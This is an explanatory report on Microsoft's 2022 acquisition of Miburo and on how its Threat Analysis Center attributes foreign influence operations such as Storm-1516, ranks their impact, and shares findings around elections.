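# Microsoft's acquisition of Miburo and the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center

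## Miburo and the 2022 purchase

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) tracks foreign governments' efforts to sway the public in other countries. It supplies its findings to Democracy Forward, Microsoft's program for protecting elections and campaigns. Microsoft formed the center in the summer of 2022, when it bought Miburo, a New York firm of about twenty people, and put Miburo's founder, the former FBI agent Clint Watts, in charge. Most of the public record on the center comes from Microsoft, and outsiders have been able to check only some of it.

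### Influence operations and attribution

An influence operation is an organized effort, often covert, to change what an audience in another country believes or does. For example, Microsoft's *Preparing for a Russian cyber offensive against Ukraine this winter* (2022) describes how the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg "troll farm", orchestrated protests in Texas and Florida in 2016. The agency needed fake accounts and an audience to do this, but it did not need to hack anything.

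A cyber-enabled influence operation combines hacking with an online influence campaign. In early January 2023 a previously unknown group, Holy Souls, announced that it had the personal details of more than 200,000 customers of Charlie Hebdo, the French satirical magazine. A month earlier the magazine had opened a contest for cartoons ridiculing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Holy Souls offered the data for sale at 20 bitcoin, then about $340,000, and released a sample, which the newspaper Le Monde verified with several people whose details were in it. Dozens of French-language accounts with false identities then spread the news on Twitter. Two more accounts, one posing as a Charlie Hebdo editor, posted screenshots of the leaked data.

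Attribution is a judgment about who is behind an operation. Microsoft's *Iran responsible for Charlie Hebdo attacks* (2023) attributed Holy Souls to an Iranian state group that the company then called NEPTUNIUM and that the US Justice Department calls Emennet Pasargad. The published evidence was mostly that the operation resembled earlier Iranian ones, which had also used an invented hacktivist group, a defaced website, a leak of private data, and false local accounts whose language contained errors obvious to native speakers. The FBI had described the same tactics in October 2022. Microsoft said the attribution rested on a larger set of intelligence that it did not publish, so readers can check only the resemblance, which an imitator could also produce.

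Microsoft has not always used the term "cyber-enabled influence operations" in the same way. In a December 2022 footnote, it defined them as targeted online campaigns to shift public opinion by manipulative or subversive means, without mentioning hacking. *Rinse and repeat*, Microsoft's May 2023 post about Iran, used the term for operations that combined offensive hacking with influence work. The post attributed 24 such operations to the Iranian government in 2022, up from seven in 2021. Under the earlier, wider definition, a propaganda campaign without any hacking would also have counted.

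### Clint Watts and his firm

Watts came to the subject from counterterrorism. According to Wikipedia's article *Clint Watts*, he graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 1995, served as an infantry officer, and joined the FBI after the attacks of September 11, 2001, where he was a special agent on a Joint Terrorism Task Force. He was also executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. According to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Clint Watts*, he also consulted for two FBI divisions and provided analysis for the US intelligence community and Special Operations Command.

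In April 2016 Watts was still testifying to a Senate committee about the Islamic State's attacks in Paris and Brussels. That August he and a colleague, Andrew Weisburd, described in The Daily Beast how stories from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik passed to pro-Russian accounts on Twitter. For a follow-up with the researcher J.M. Berger, they studied 7,000 pro-Trump accounts over two and a half years. In March 2017 the Senate Intelligence Committee called Watts as an expert witness on Russian interference, and the hearing made him widely known. A year later he published a book on the subject, *Messing With the Enemy*.

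Miburo was his consulting business. ITPro's *Microsoft bolsters threat intelligence capabilities with Miburo acquisition* describes its work as analysis, consulting and training on detecting and responding to foreign information operations. CRN's *Microsoft Acquires Firm That Specializes In Identifying Foreign Cyber Threats* places the firm in Cold Spring, New York. Both articles say it began in 2012. The Wikipedia article, citing an archived copy of Miburo's own website, gives January 2013, which could be only weeks later.

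### The study of Chinese influencers

In October 2020 Watts told CBS News that Russia was the threat until election day, but that from 2021 on it would be China. Miburo's best-documented research focused on China. Its *The One Like One Share Initiative* catalogued nearly 100 people who posted as lifestyle bloggers on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and other platforms while working for Chinese state media. Together they had more than 11 million followers and posted in at least two dozen languages, from Arabic, Hausa and Spanish to Esperanto. They were overwhelmingly young women, and most had ties to China Radio International, a state broadcaster. Some had gained as many as two million followers within about two years.

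The analysts also found that some of the influencers' posts built rapport by praising the language, culture or religion of the target country, while others promoted Chinese culture, technology and economic progress. The influencers mixed in political posts that answered criticism of China and varied with the audience. Those who posted in Arabic, for instance, often disputed that China oppresses its Muslim minorities. The themes were so uniform that Miburo judged that the influencers "likely receive centralized direction" from the Chinese government. It also said that it had probably not found the whole network.

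The study has stronger evidence of who these people were than of what they achieved. Others can check whether someone works for a state broadcaster, and China Media Project's *Personal Brands for Party Agendas* (2022) separately identified Chinese state-media employees who had removed their employers from their social media profiles. One of them had described himself two years earlier as an editor at CGTN, China's state-run international television network. Miburo's inference of central direction is weaker, since colleagues at one broadcaster might repeat the same themes without an order for each post. Follower counts show how many people could see a message but are little evidence of how many believed it, and Miburo had no measurements to support its warning that the network would in time "convince the world to trust the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

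On March 30, 2022, the Associated Press reported on the research in an article that The Independent ran as *How China's TikTok, Facebook influencers push propaganda* (2022). By then Miburo had counted at least 200 influencers in 38 languages. In their own review, the reporters identified dozens of accounts with more than 10 million followers combined. One belonged to Vica Li, a self-described "life blogger" with 1.4 million followers. She told them that she had created her channels on her own, but CGTN listed her as a digital reporter, and at least nine people managed her Facebook page. In a longer version in the Taipei Times (2022), the reporters added that nearly all of the profiles ran Facebook ads aimed at users outside China. They also found that Facebook and Instagram often labeled an account as state media when YouTube and TikTok did not. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese Embassy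 in Washington, replied that Chinese journalists work independently and that nobody should assume the government leads them.

Watts's team kept counting influencers after the move to Microsoft. In September 2023, Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* reported more than 230 influencers, with at least 103 million followers in at least 40 languages. The number of influencers had a little more than doubled since Miburo's first study, while the number of followers had grown about ninefold. Some of the increase may be real, and some may come from a longer search that found bigger accounts or from counting the same followers on several platforms. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed.

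Miburo also investigated accounts with no known owner. The Michigan Star's *Thousands of Accounts Spreading Chinese State Propaganda Are Evading Bans* reports that Miburo traced a coordinated campaign of more than 2,000 accounts that repeated Chinese government positions on US platforms, including denials of the mistreatment of Uyghurs. Without a staff list, analysts have to infer the sponsor of such accounts from the accounts' behavior. Watts received his harshest criticism for this kind of inference.

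### The dispute over Hamilton 68

Hamilton 68 was a public web dashboard that showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts supposedly linked to Russian influence activity. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group within the German Marshall Fund, hosted it from August 2017 to December 2018. According to the John Locke Foundation, the journalist Matt Taibbi said that Watts conceived it. Reporters frequently cited the dashboard, often as a measure of what "Russian bots" were promoting that day. They could not check the list of accounts because the Alliance kept it secret.

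Twitter's own staff had examined the accounts on the list and concluded that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Taibbi published their internal messages in January 2023 as part of the Twitter Files, a series of reports based on Twitter's records. Yoel Roth, a Twitter executive, wanted to tell the Alliance that Twitter would publish the list if the Alliance did not. Another message, quoted at the top of Soave's *Twitter Files* (2023), proposed calling out the dashboard as "bullshit". Taibbi also interviewed people on the list. A day after his first report, he argued in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* that the dashboard took the real opinions of real people and falsely declared them part of a Russian network, and he called it one of the great media frauds of all time.

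The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in its *Fact Sheet* that it had never presented the accounts as Russian bots. Its team had started with accounts that engaged with content from Russian state media and known influence operations, then used an algorithm, based on techniques that Berger developed, to pick the most influential accounts in those networks. The published method covered accounts that amplified Russian messages "wittingly or unwittingly". A clarification from the time said that some were bots, some were trolls and some were real users, many of them outside Russia. The Alliance argued that journalists and politicians had dropped these qualifications despite its efforts to correct them.

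It also defended one of the dashboard's most controversial results, that Russia-linked accounts had pushed the hashtag #releasethememo. Data that Twitter released nearly a year later contained more than 5,000 uses of the hashtag by accounts that Twitter tied to foreign operations. But while the hashtag was current, the Alliance's own analysis had put the Russia-linked share of its traffic at "a very, very small percentage".

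The Alliance has the stronger argument on the narrow question of bots, because its qualifications were in print while the dashboard was running. Those qualifications do not answer Taibbi's main complaint. The Alliance concedes that the list included genuine Americans and that its team did not individually review every account. If a person shares RT's view of the war in Syria and links to its articles, such an algorithm cannot distinguish whether the view came from Moscow. The dashboard could show what a group of accounts was discussing but not that Russia had started the discussion, and the phrase "Russian influence" in the public tool's description encouraged people to conclude that it had.

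The Alliance changed its method after what it calls frank and constructive debates with Roth's team. The successor, Hamilton 2.0, follows only accounts that openly belong to governments and state media. Taibbi's reports appeared nearly seven months after Microsoft completed its purchase of Miburo, so the Twitter messages were not public when the company decided to buy. Critics had, however, attacked the original dashboard's method while it was still online.

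### What Microsoft bought, and why

Tom Burt, Microsoft's corporate vice president for Customer Security and Trust, announced the purchase on June 14, 2022, and the two companies completed it on July 1. Microsoft did not disclose the price. Panettieri (2022), in *Microsoft Acquires Miburo for Threat Intelligence, Detection and Response Security*, counted 21 Miburo employees on LinkedIn. Burt said in his announcement that they could detect and attribute influence campaigns in 16 languages.

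Panettieri placed the deal alongside Microsoft's other security purchases, including RiskIQ, a threat intelligence company, and CyberX, an industrial equipment security company. Miburo was an odd fit among them because it mainly offered people who could read foreign media and social networks and work out who was behind them.

Before buying Miburo, Microsoft already had the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), which identifies hacking groups from technical evidence, such as the servers they use and the malicious software they leave behind. Jeremy Dallman, a program manager there, said in The CyberWire's *Security Unlocked* (2021) that his job included finding the best tools for the center's analysts and building partnerships across the security industry, since state hackers don't target only Microsoft's customers.

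The company also had a Threat Context Analysis team, which worked out why a government might want to break into a particular network. Fanta Orr, the first person to hold the job, came to Microsoft after nearly 14 years in public service to fill a position that opened in 2019. In Microsoft's *Putting cyber threat intelligence into geopolitical context*, she described the work as combining cyber threat analysis with geopolitical intelligence, and recalled that she and her colleagues "built the plane while flying".

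Burt wrote that Miburo's analysts would work with both teams and with Microsoft's data scientists. In Microsoft's announcement, he said the purchase would expand the company's ability to detect and analyze new attacks and to show how foreign actors use information operations "in conjunction with other cyber-attacks". The second reason describes a real gap, which SEABORGIUM, a Russia-affiliated group, illustrates. MSTIC had tracked the group's phishing, or use of deceptive messages to steal passwords, and the data thefts that followed. But SEABORGIUM also used allegedly stolen material to sow distrust of the British government, and tracking that part of the operation requires watching where the documents surface, who promotes them and to which audience. The *Digital Threat Analysis Center (DTAC) posts* page of Microsoft's security blog lists the article on disrupting SEABORGIUM's phishing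 among the work of Watts's new unit, so the two groups of analysts evidently worked together on the case.

Burt named no country as the reason for the deal, but CRN linked the purchase to fears of cyberattacks arising from Russia's war in Ukraine, then in its fourth month. Burt also spoke of adversaries who threatened "the very foundations of our democracy". Countering them is a broader aim than protecting customers, and success is harder to test. A first visible result came in November 2022, when Microsoft added a section on influence operations to its annual report on digital threats. Microsoft's *Nation-state cyberattacks become more brazen as authoritarian leaders ramp up aggression* (2022) attributed the new section to "new investments in analysis and data science", which presumably included Miburo.

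### From DTAC to MTAC

Watts joined Microsoft as general manager of the Digital Threat Analysis Center, or DTAC, and the Charlie Hebdo attribution of February 2023 appeared under that name. *Rinse and repeat*, dated May 2, 2023, still gave Watts that title. Microsoft's *Russia’s influence networks in Sahel activated after coups*, a report on Russian propaganda after the coup in Niger dated September 1, 2023, carries the heading "Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC)." Microsoft therefore renamed the unit between May and September 2023.

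MTAC has since adopted at least the job title used by its older neighboring team. In the job advertisement *Threat Context Analyst*, Microsoft sought someone with knowledge of Russian influence operations to work in MTAC. Orr was the first to hold that title. The advertisement places MTAC in Customer Security and Trust, as Burt had planned for Miburo, and in Microsoft Global Affairs. Both belong to the company's legal and external affairs group.

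## How the center identifies and ranks influence operations

### Remit and staff

Microsoft describes MTAC's main job as monitoring and disrupting "nation-state-driven influence campaigns designed to mislead the public and erode trust". This includes cyber-enabled influence operations, for which MSTIC contributes technical findings and MTAC provides the geopolitical context. The center also tracks the malicious use of AI. In GZERO Media's *Foreign Influence, Cyberspace, and Geopolitics* (2023), a podcast episode produced in partnership with Microsoft, Watts said his team followed Russia, Iran and China every day.

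In that interview, in November 2023, Watts put the staff at 28, up from about 20 at Miburo. He thought his team spoke 13 languages, fewer than the 16 Burt had announced in 2022, but he was speaking from memory, so the number may not have fallen. Microsoft's later article *5 things you need to know about tracking today’s nation-state threats* says the team speaks at least 16 languages, covering most of Europe, all of Latin America and nearly all of the Middle East. The analysts come from academia, journalism, think tanks and government, and each speaks at least one language besides English.

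Watts compared the center to a newspaper. Each analyst has a beat, such as Russian influence operations in Africa, and new analysts join teams of three or four people with different skills. One member might understand cybersecurity and another data science, while a former journalist or student of international relations knows the region.

### From posts to actors

Analysts start by reading discussions in the communities they cover and looking for things that are out of place, such as a phrase that no native speaker would use in that context. GZERO Media's interview includes an example from about 2014, when the best technical sign of a Russian account was the time of day it was active. The operators worked in shifts on Moscow time, so their fake American accounts were often active at 2 a.m., talking mostly about Syria.

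Once analysts have a lead, they use data tools to find related accounts and websites. They check whether a group of accounts posts at the same times and changes subject together, from Venezuela one day to Cuba the next. They also look at where websites are hosted. In one investigation, the center found more than 30 sites running from the same three IP addresses, all carrying material from Beijing for local readers who didn't know its origin. A shared address is a useful clue but can mislead, because cheap hosting companies often put unrelated customers on one server.

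Microsoft has an advantage over most outside researchers when an operation involves hacking, because MTAC can match leaked documents to a theft that MSTIC has already traced. According to Watts, the first person to leak is usually "in bed with the hacker". Such a match is better evidence than similar style, but outsiders generally can't check it because they don't have MSTIC's records.

The center calls the resulting cluster an actor, which Microsoft defines as a set of activities that use the same techniques and infrastructure to put out a consistent message to a specific audience. An actor is not a person and need not match any one organization. Analysts can therefore be confident that one operation produced a hundred posts while knowing little about who paid for it.

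Analysts attribute new material mostly by comparing it with what they already know. Microsoft says they seldom encounter an unfamiliar actor, because operators tend to keep using methods that work. During the 2024 US election, analysts could be "quite sure" within minutes who had made a piece of content. This shortcut is sensible, but if analysts linked a method to the wrong group the first time, they would repeat the mistake every time they recognized the method.

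The last step, linking an operator to a government, is harder when the operator is a contractor, because identifying the company does not identify its client. According to Microsoft, many of the most persistent actors are private companies that work for governments, and they are often better at audience analysis and online marketing than officials were. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) describes one of them, Rybar, which presents itself as a grassroots military blogger. Its leaders include former employees of the Russian Defense Ministry and of the media group of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman behind the Internet Research Agency. Rybar has worked for Rostec, a state corporation, and MTAC "assesses" that the Russian Presidential Administration supplies some of its resources.

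In the same report, Microsoft is more confident about Doppelganger, a network of fake news outlets. It judges that the teams running two of the outlets "almost certainly" work at the direction of ANO Dialog, a Russian state organization. ANO Dialog employees had created both outlets within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. US Justice Department disclosures in September 2024 supported the connection. Microsoft does not assign a probability to "assesses" or "almost certainly", so readers can tell which judgment is more confident but not how often Microsoft expects to be wrong.

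### Storm and Flood

Since April 2023, Microsoft has used weather-themed names for the groups it tracks. According to its naming guide, a new or developing cluster of activity is temporarily labeled "Storm" with a four-digit number until the company has high confidence about the origin or identity of whoever is behind it. "Flood" is the family name for influence operations. Rybar, for example, went from Storm-1841 to Volga Flood, and Doppelganger is now Ruza Flood.

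Microsoft gives state hacking groups a family name based on their country, such as Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China and Sandstorm for Iran. The Iranian group that Microsoft blamed for the Charlie Hebdo operation is now called Cotton Sandstorm, although it is known partly for influence work. Microsoft sometimes knows the origin of a group with a Storm number. For example, the guide lists Storm-2035 as an Iranian influence operation.

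The guide lists Storm-1516, a prolific Russian actor, twice. One row gives it as an earlier name for Neva Flood, along with CopyCop, a network of fake news sites. Another row still lists Storm-1516 separately, without explanation, and may be a leftover. French government analysts instead treat CopyCop as a distinct network that serves Storm-1516 and other Russian operations. Any count of actors therefore depends partly on how analysts choose to separate them.

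### Scale, stakes and stickiness

MTAC ranks actors by impact and pays less attention to how much they produce. Microsoft defines impact by three tests:

- Scale is reach, such as how many people see or click on the content.
- Stakes are high when a politically sensitive story comes out at a sensitive time and reaches an audience that relies on that information.
- Stickiness is how long the content lasts, including how often it jumps between platforms and how often people rework and reshare it.

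Scale matters only when something is at stake, so a harmless viral video would rank low however many people watched it. Microsoft has published no formula for the ranking, so it is unclear how analysts would compare a story that ten million people saw for a day with one that circulated among fifty thousand voters for a year.

By this definition, MTAC estimates that about 5% of actors cause 95% of the impact. This is roughly plausible, since a few accounts get most of the attention on any social network. But Microsoft doesn't give the data behind the estimate, the period it covers or a list of the actors. In April 2024, Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* said that MTAC had tracked at least 70 Russian actors spreading disinformation about Ukraine. If the estimate applied to them, three or four would cause 95% of the impact. The 5% figure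 would change if analysts merged a few small actors or split a large one. Analysts probably also look most closely at the actors they consider important, and so find more of those actors' impact.

The center also publishes counts of output. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that MTAC recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026. This count is evidence of effort, but little evidence of impact by the center's own tests.

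### Storm-1516, step by step

Storm-1516 is the best case for testing the method because several groups outside Microsoft have studied it. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub spotted the activity first, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). The most detailed public account is a May 2025 report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference. The report covers 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025.

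The earliest case began in August 2023, when a man calling himself Mohammed Al-Alawi, supposedly an Egyptian journalist, claimed that the mother-in-law of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a $5 million property at an Egyptian resort. That December, a supposed brother said that Ukrainian intelligence had murdered Al-Alawi for the story. Egyptian newspapers, which the operators had probably paid, published the accusation, and Egypt's interior ministry had to deny it.

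By April 2024, Microsoft had described a three-stage process for spreading a story, which begins with someone posing as a whistleblower. VIGINUM found that in 45 of the 77 operations, the operators first posted the story from throwaway accounts. In at least half of the operations, they then "laundered" it through foreign outlets, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, to make it seem to come from an independent newspaper. In at least seven cases, the outlet labeled the article as sponsored or promoted, and one outlet, The South African, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros. Finally, pro-Russian influencers and fake news sites spread the story to its intended audience. According to Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), Americans repeat the story after days or weeks, probably without knowing where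 it started.

The public evidence for attributing these stories to one actor is strong. The same sequence recurs with many of the same outlets and influencers, and VIGINUM tied at least 293 websites to CopyCop because they were registered, configured and used in similar ways. Some clues are weaker. For example, three YouTube accounts that launched different stories in September 2023 were all created on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them from one supplier, but different actors could have used the same supplier.

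The center also identifies groups by their habits. In September 2024 Microsoft attributed a false hit-and-run story about Kamala Harris to Storm-1516 partly because it followed the group's "tried-and-true method", with an actor on video and a fake San Francisco news site created days before. CBS News had already debunked the story, but according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian troll farm behind fake story about supposed Harris hit and run*, Microsoft was the first to name Russia as the source. VIGINUM later included accusations that Harris had caused road accidents in its own list. Other researchers now use the same approach. In 2026 DFRLab linked four falsehoods about the Baltic states to Storm-1516 based on the known history of the accounts involved and the group's habit of cloning news sites.

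The evidence is weaker on who runs the operation. Microsoft judged in 2024 that Storm-1516 was an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, possibly run by its veterans from St. Petersburg. VIGINUM could not confirm all of this, but it found that at least 17 of the outlets Storm-1516 used had earlier served Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's wider influence organization. In October 2023, Storm-1516 also promoted a fake recruitment site for Ukraine's Azov battalion ten days after Lakhta set it up. VIGINUM reasonably concludes that the two must have coordinated, but coordination alone does not show that one is an offshoot of the other.

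VIGINUM confirmed that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, runs CopyCop's infrastructure. The US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and funding deepfakes, but VIGINUM could not establish that it took a direct part. Western officials believe that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, backs Storm-1516, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Ukrainian intelligence says that a GRU unit paid for the group's servers and AI tools. Readers can check a website's registration themselves, but they mostly have to trust intelligence services, and the documents those services gave to reporters, about the GRU's role.

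Storm-1516 does well on all three of the center's tests of impact. Clemson's researchers found that the Al-Alawi murder story appeared in 35% of posts on X containing the word "Zelensky" in the 48 hours after its release. The stakes were high because many of the stories accused Ukraine's leaders of stealing Western aid while Western governments were deciding whether to send more. One such story, from November 2023, claimed that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated it when explaining why he opposed further aid, which is also good evidence of stickiness.

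The center's three tests do not measure persuasion. Some of the people posting about the murder may have been debunking the claim, and a politician can repeat a convenient story to defend a position he already holds. To find out whether Storm-1516 changed anyone's mind, researchers would need to compare the views of people who saw its stories with those of similar people who did not, which the tests do not do.

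### Imitation and withheld evidence

As in the Charlie Hebdo case, familiar tactics could be the work of an imitator. Storm-1516's operators have tried to mislead people about the source of propaganda. VIGINUM found that they forged a Ukrainian Telegram channel's branding to make a staged video of soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump seem to have first appeared there. In March 2024 they spread a story that the US State Department was secretly running Doppelganger. An imitator would find it much harder to fake a match in style, servers, payments and stolen documents all at once. Microsoft often doesn't specify in its public reports which of these kinds of evidence it had.

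The center has good reasons to withhold some of its evidence. Operators evidently read the reports about them. From January 2024, CopyCop's operators hid more of their sites behind an anonymizing service and stopped making mistakes that public reports had described. Microsoft observed that Ruza Flood began moving its outlets to new web addresses within days of the US government seizing the old ones. Watts also cites customers' privacy, which matters when the evidence comes from a break-in at a customer's network. Publicity can also help a weak operation, so Microsoft warned journalists and officials against exaggerating the threat from Russian hacktivist groups.

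Even so, VIGINUM published a list of all 77 operations, with web addresses, and marked the links it could not confirm. It is not a fully independent check, because it works for a government that Storm-1516 has targeted and drew partly on earlier research, including Microsoft's. But its report gives outsiders much more to test than Microsoft's reports do. The case for secrecy is weakest for the 5% estimate, because Microsoft could explain how it counted actors and scored their impact without revealing a customer or a server.

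## How findings reach Democracy Forward, campaigns and the public

### Intelligence and support

The center can rarely stop an influence operation by itself. Storm-1516, for example, spreads its stories through X and fake news sites, which Microsoft does not own. The center's findings help only if they reach someone who can act on them, such as a campaign, a newsroom, a government or the company that runs the platform.

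Democracy Forward works directly with several of these groups. It supports the people and institutions that the operators target, and MTAC supplies intelligence about those operators. Ginny Badanes, Democracy Forward's general manager, has written posts for Microsoft on local news, information literacy and the program's work against deepfakes at the 2024 party conventions. In July 2023 she announced support for the Election Technology Initiative of the Council of State Governments. The initiative's first project was ElectionGuard, Microsoft's software for making vote counts verifiable.

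Microsoft's web page *Tech for Society* links Democracy Forward and the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) by presenting MTAC's public reports as part of the company's election work. In March 2026 its "Threat intelligence" entry pointed readers to the center's reports on foreign influence, although it called MTAC the "Microsoft Threat Assessment Center". Other entries described security services for political groups, journalists and human rights organizations, and a $10 million investment by Microsoft and OpenAI, with the Lenfest Institute, to help local newsrooms use AI. Microsoft does not say on the page whether campaigns or election offices receive anything from the center that other readers don't.

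Microsoft also did both kinds of work before the 2024 US election. On November 7, 2023, according to Microsoft, its president, Brad Smith, and Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, announced new steps to protect elections, including commitments to voters, candidates, campaigns and election authorities. *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence*, an MTAC report, probably came out within a few months of these commitments, since Microsoft lists it between reports from September 2023 and February 2024.

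### Warnings, briefings and reports

When an operation involves hacking, Microsoft can warn the victim. Its free AccountGuard service provides security protections and threat alerts to democratic institutions, journalists and nongovernmental organizations. Microsoft announced in March 2021 that it was expanding the service for high-risk customers in 31 democracies. The June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Tech for Society* describes another expansion, to Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

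An early alert can also help a campaign counter the influence part of a hack-and-leak operation, because if it knows what the hackers took, it can prepare for the material's publication. Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up* (2024) cites US government disclosures about one such operation, in which Iranian hackers sent "stolen, non-public material" from Donald Trump's campaign to people then associated with Joe Biden's campaign and to news organizations.

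Account alerts don't help against a story that requires no hacking, such as the hit-and-run hoax about Kamala Harris. In that case, Microsoft could instead name the source.

Microsoft also shares intelligence with governments. MTAC's page lists collaboration with "democratic governments" among the center's principles, but doesn't name them or describe what they receive. Microsoft gets information from governments as well. In his October 2024 post, Watts presented the center's findings alongside recent US disclosures, including the indictment of three Iranians for the operation against Trump's campaign.

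Public reports reach the most people. The center published a numbered series on the 2024 US election. The fifth and last report, Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, China continue influence campaigns in final weeks before Election Day* (2024), ended with scenarios to look out for in the final days. Watts presented the findings in his blog post on October 23. ABC News' *Efforts by Russia, Iran and China to sway US voters may escalate* reported them to a national audience with 13 days of voting left. It quoted his advice that "voters, government institutions, candidates and parties must remain vigilant", especially in the 48 hours before and after Election Day. Such general advice can prepare people for a fake story, but a particular candidate can't learn from it that one is coming.

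### What Microsoft does with false content

The *Tech for Society* page of March 2026 also sets out four principles for Microsoft's own products:

- Microsoft will respect freedom of expression and its customers' ability to create, publish and search for information.
- It will give priority to content that counters foreign cyber influence operations, using "internal and trusted third-party data".
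- It will not willingly profit from foreign influence content or actors.
- It will work to prevent its products from being used to amplify such content.

None of the four commits Microsoft to labeling claims as false. The company's Content Integrity tools, which it expanded for elections in April 2024, let a campaign or newsroom attach a signal to its content showing where it came from. This lets Microsoft avoid ruling on political claims, but the signal doesn't identify fake videos. It helps viewers spot fakes only if they look for it and become suspicious when it is missing.

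The principles still require Microsoft to judge sources, and attribution matters more than fact-checking in those judgments. A true article could lose prominence if it appeared on a site that belongs to a Russian influence operation, while the principles would not cover a false article by an American partisan. They do not name MTAC, but its findings are an obvious candidate for the "internal" data.

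That makes a mistaken attribution more harmful. In the Hamilton 68 dispute, people objected to finding their accounts on a list of supposed Russian influence. If a company makes the same mistake in a search engine, the owner of a wrongly identified site may lose readers without learning why. A visible label would at least let the owner dispute the attribution.

### The argument over exposure

Publishing a finding can also help the operator, because Microsoft's report brings the fake story new readers. A contractor may also be able to use the report, or the news coverage that follows, to persuade its client that the operation was worth paying for.

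A more serious objection is that constant warnings may weaken trust in elections, which is often what the operators want. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* describes "perception hacking", in which a foreign government uses social media to cast doubt on an election, sometimes by promoting claims of interference that never happened. An exaggerated warning from a trusted company could have a similar effect.

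Watts came close to exaggerating in October 2024. In the news release that ABC quoted, he said history had shown that foreign actors' ability to spread deceptive content quickly can "significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes". The Council's article says it is "notoriously difficult" to tell whether such a campaign has ever swayed an election, because too many other things influence voters. Microsoft's claims would be easier to defend if it described what an operation did and how far it spread, without implying that it could decide the result.

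The best argument for disclosure is that it reveals where stories come from, which operations like Storm-1516 work hard to hide. An ordinary fact-check does not give journalists, platforms and voters that information. Even after a fact-check of the Harris story, for instance, readers could have taken it for a domestic hoax.

It is uncertain how much this changes anyone's mind. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", and that the Russian operators succeed by reinforcing what people already believe. If he is right, the critics' worry about spreading the story further is less serious, but exposure is also less useful, because someone who already thinks a candidate is corrupt may not care that a video came from Russia.

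Timing and wording can reduce the risk. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) described a Storm-1516 attack on a Democratic candidate for the US Senate but did not name the candidate or detail the accusation. A new account with few followers posted two fake videos on X on a Tuesday in October 2026, and a network of 15 suspected bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three large accounts reposted one of the videos. One video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea.

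By late Wednesday X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had removed their posts, but much of the audience had already seen the video. Publicly exposing a fake that has spread this widely won't spread it much further. When a fake has reached only a few hundred people, privately warning the candidate and the platform is usually better.

### Where the findings have gone since October 2024

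The center published regularly until the 2024 election. As of July 2026, Microsoft's list of Watts's posts included twelve from February 2023 to October 23, 2024, and none newer. In March 2026, the newest election report on MTAC's page was also the one from October 2024.

The center kept working. The same page advertised MTAC findings on how governments used AI in influence operations in the first half of 2025, and MTAC's count of Storm-1516's videos extends into 2026. The list of posts does not show that Microsoft closed the center, reduced its staff or told it to publish less. Watts may have stopped writing for that blog.

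Some of the work on influence operations has appeared in the Digital Defense Report, Microsoft's annual review of security threats. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (Microsoft, 2025), a post dated October 16, 2025, presented the sixth edition. That edition includes sections on China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, and one on governments' abuse of AI in influence operations (Microsoft, 2025).

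The annual Microsoft Digital Defense Report is a poor substitute for warnings during a campaign. The 2025 edition covered July 2024 to June 2025, so a reader who relied on it could have waited 15 months to learn about something that happened in the first month. *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026) introduced the next edition on October 1, about five weeks before the US midterm elections, but that edition's reporting period had ended in June.

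Influence operations are also less prominent in the new edition. The contents list in Microsoft (2026) has a heading for "Nation-state and geopolitical threats" but none that mentions influence operations, though that chapter may discuss them. The ten main takeaways in Microsoft (2026) include a warning that synthetic content is eroding confidence in digital communications, but they do not mention influence operations or elections.

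Badanes signed her posts as general manager of Democracy Forward until July 2024, but on September 15, 2026, she signed one as general manager of Tech for Society. The Tech for Society page covers elections and journalism, along with human rights and justice. Microsoft may have renamed Democracy Forward or made it part of a larger group, but her new title alone doesn't show which. The June 2026 version of the page no longer names MTAC, but this is weak evidence about how closely the two teams work together.

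### The 2026 midterms and the federal retreat

Badanes's September post, "2026 midterm elections: Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI", belongs to the support side of Microsoft's work. For intelligence on the Russian operations, NPR relied on Clemson, Alethea and Graphika, a company that analyzes online communities. These organizations were still using the name Storm-1516, which follows Microsoft's naming system, but NPR's article does not cite Microsoft. The center may have given its findings to campaigns or officials privately.

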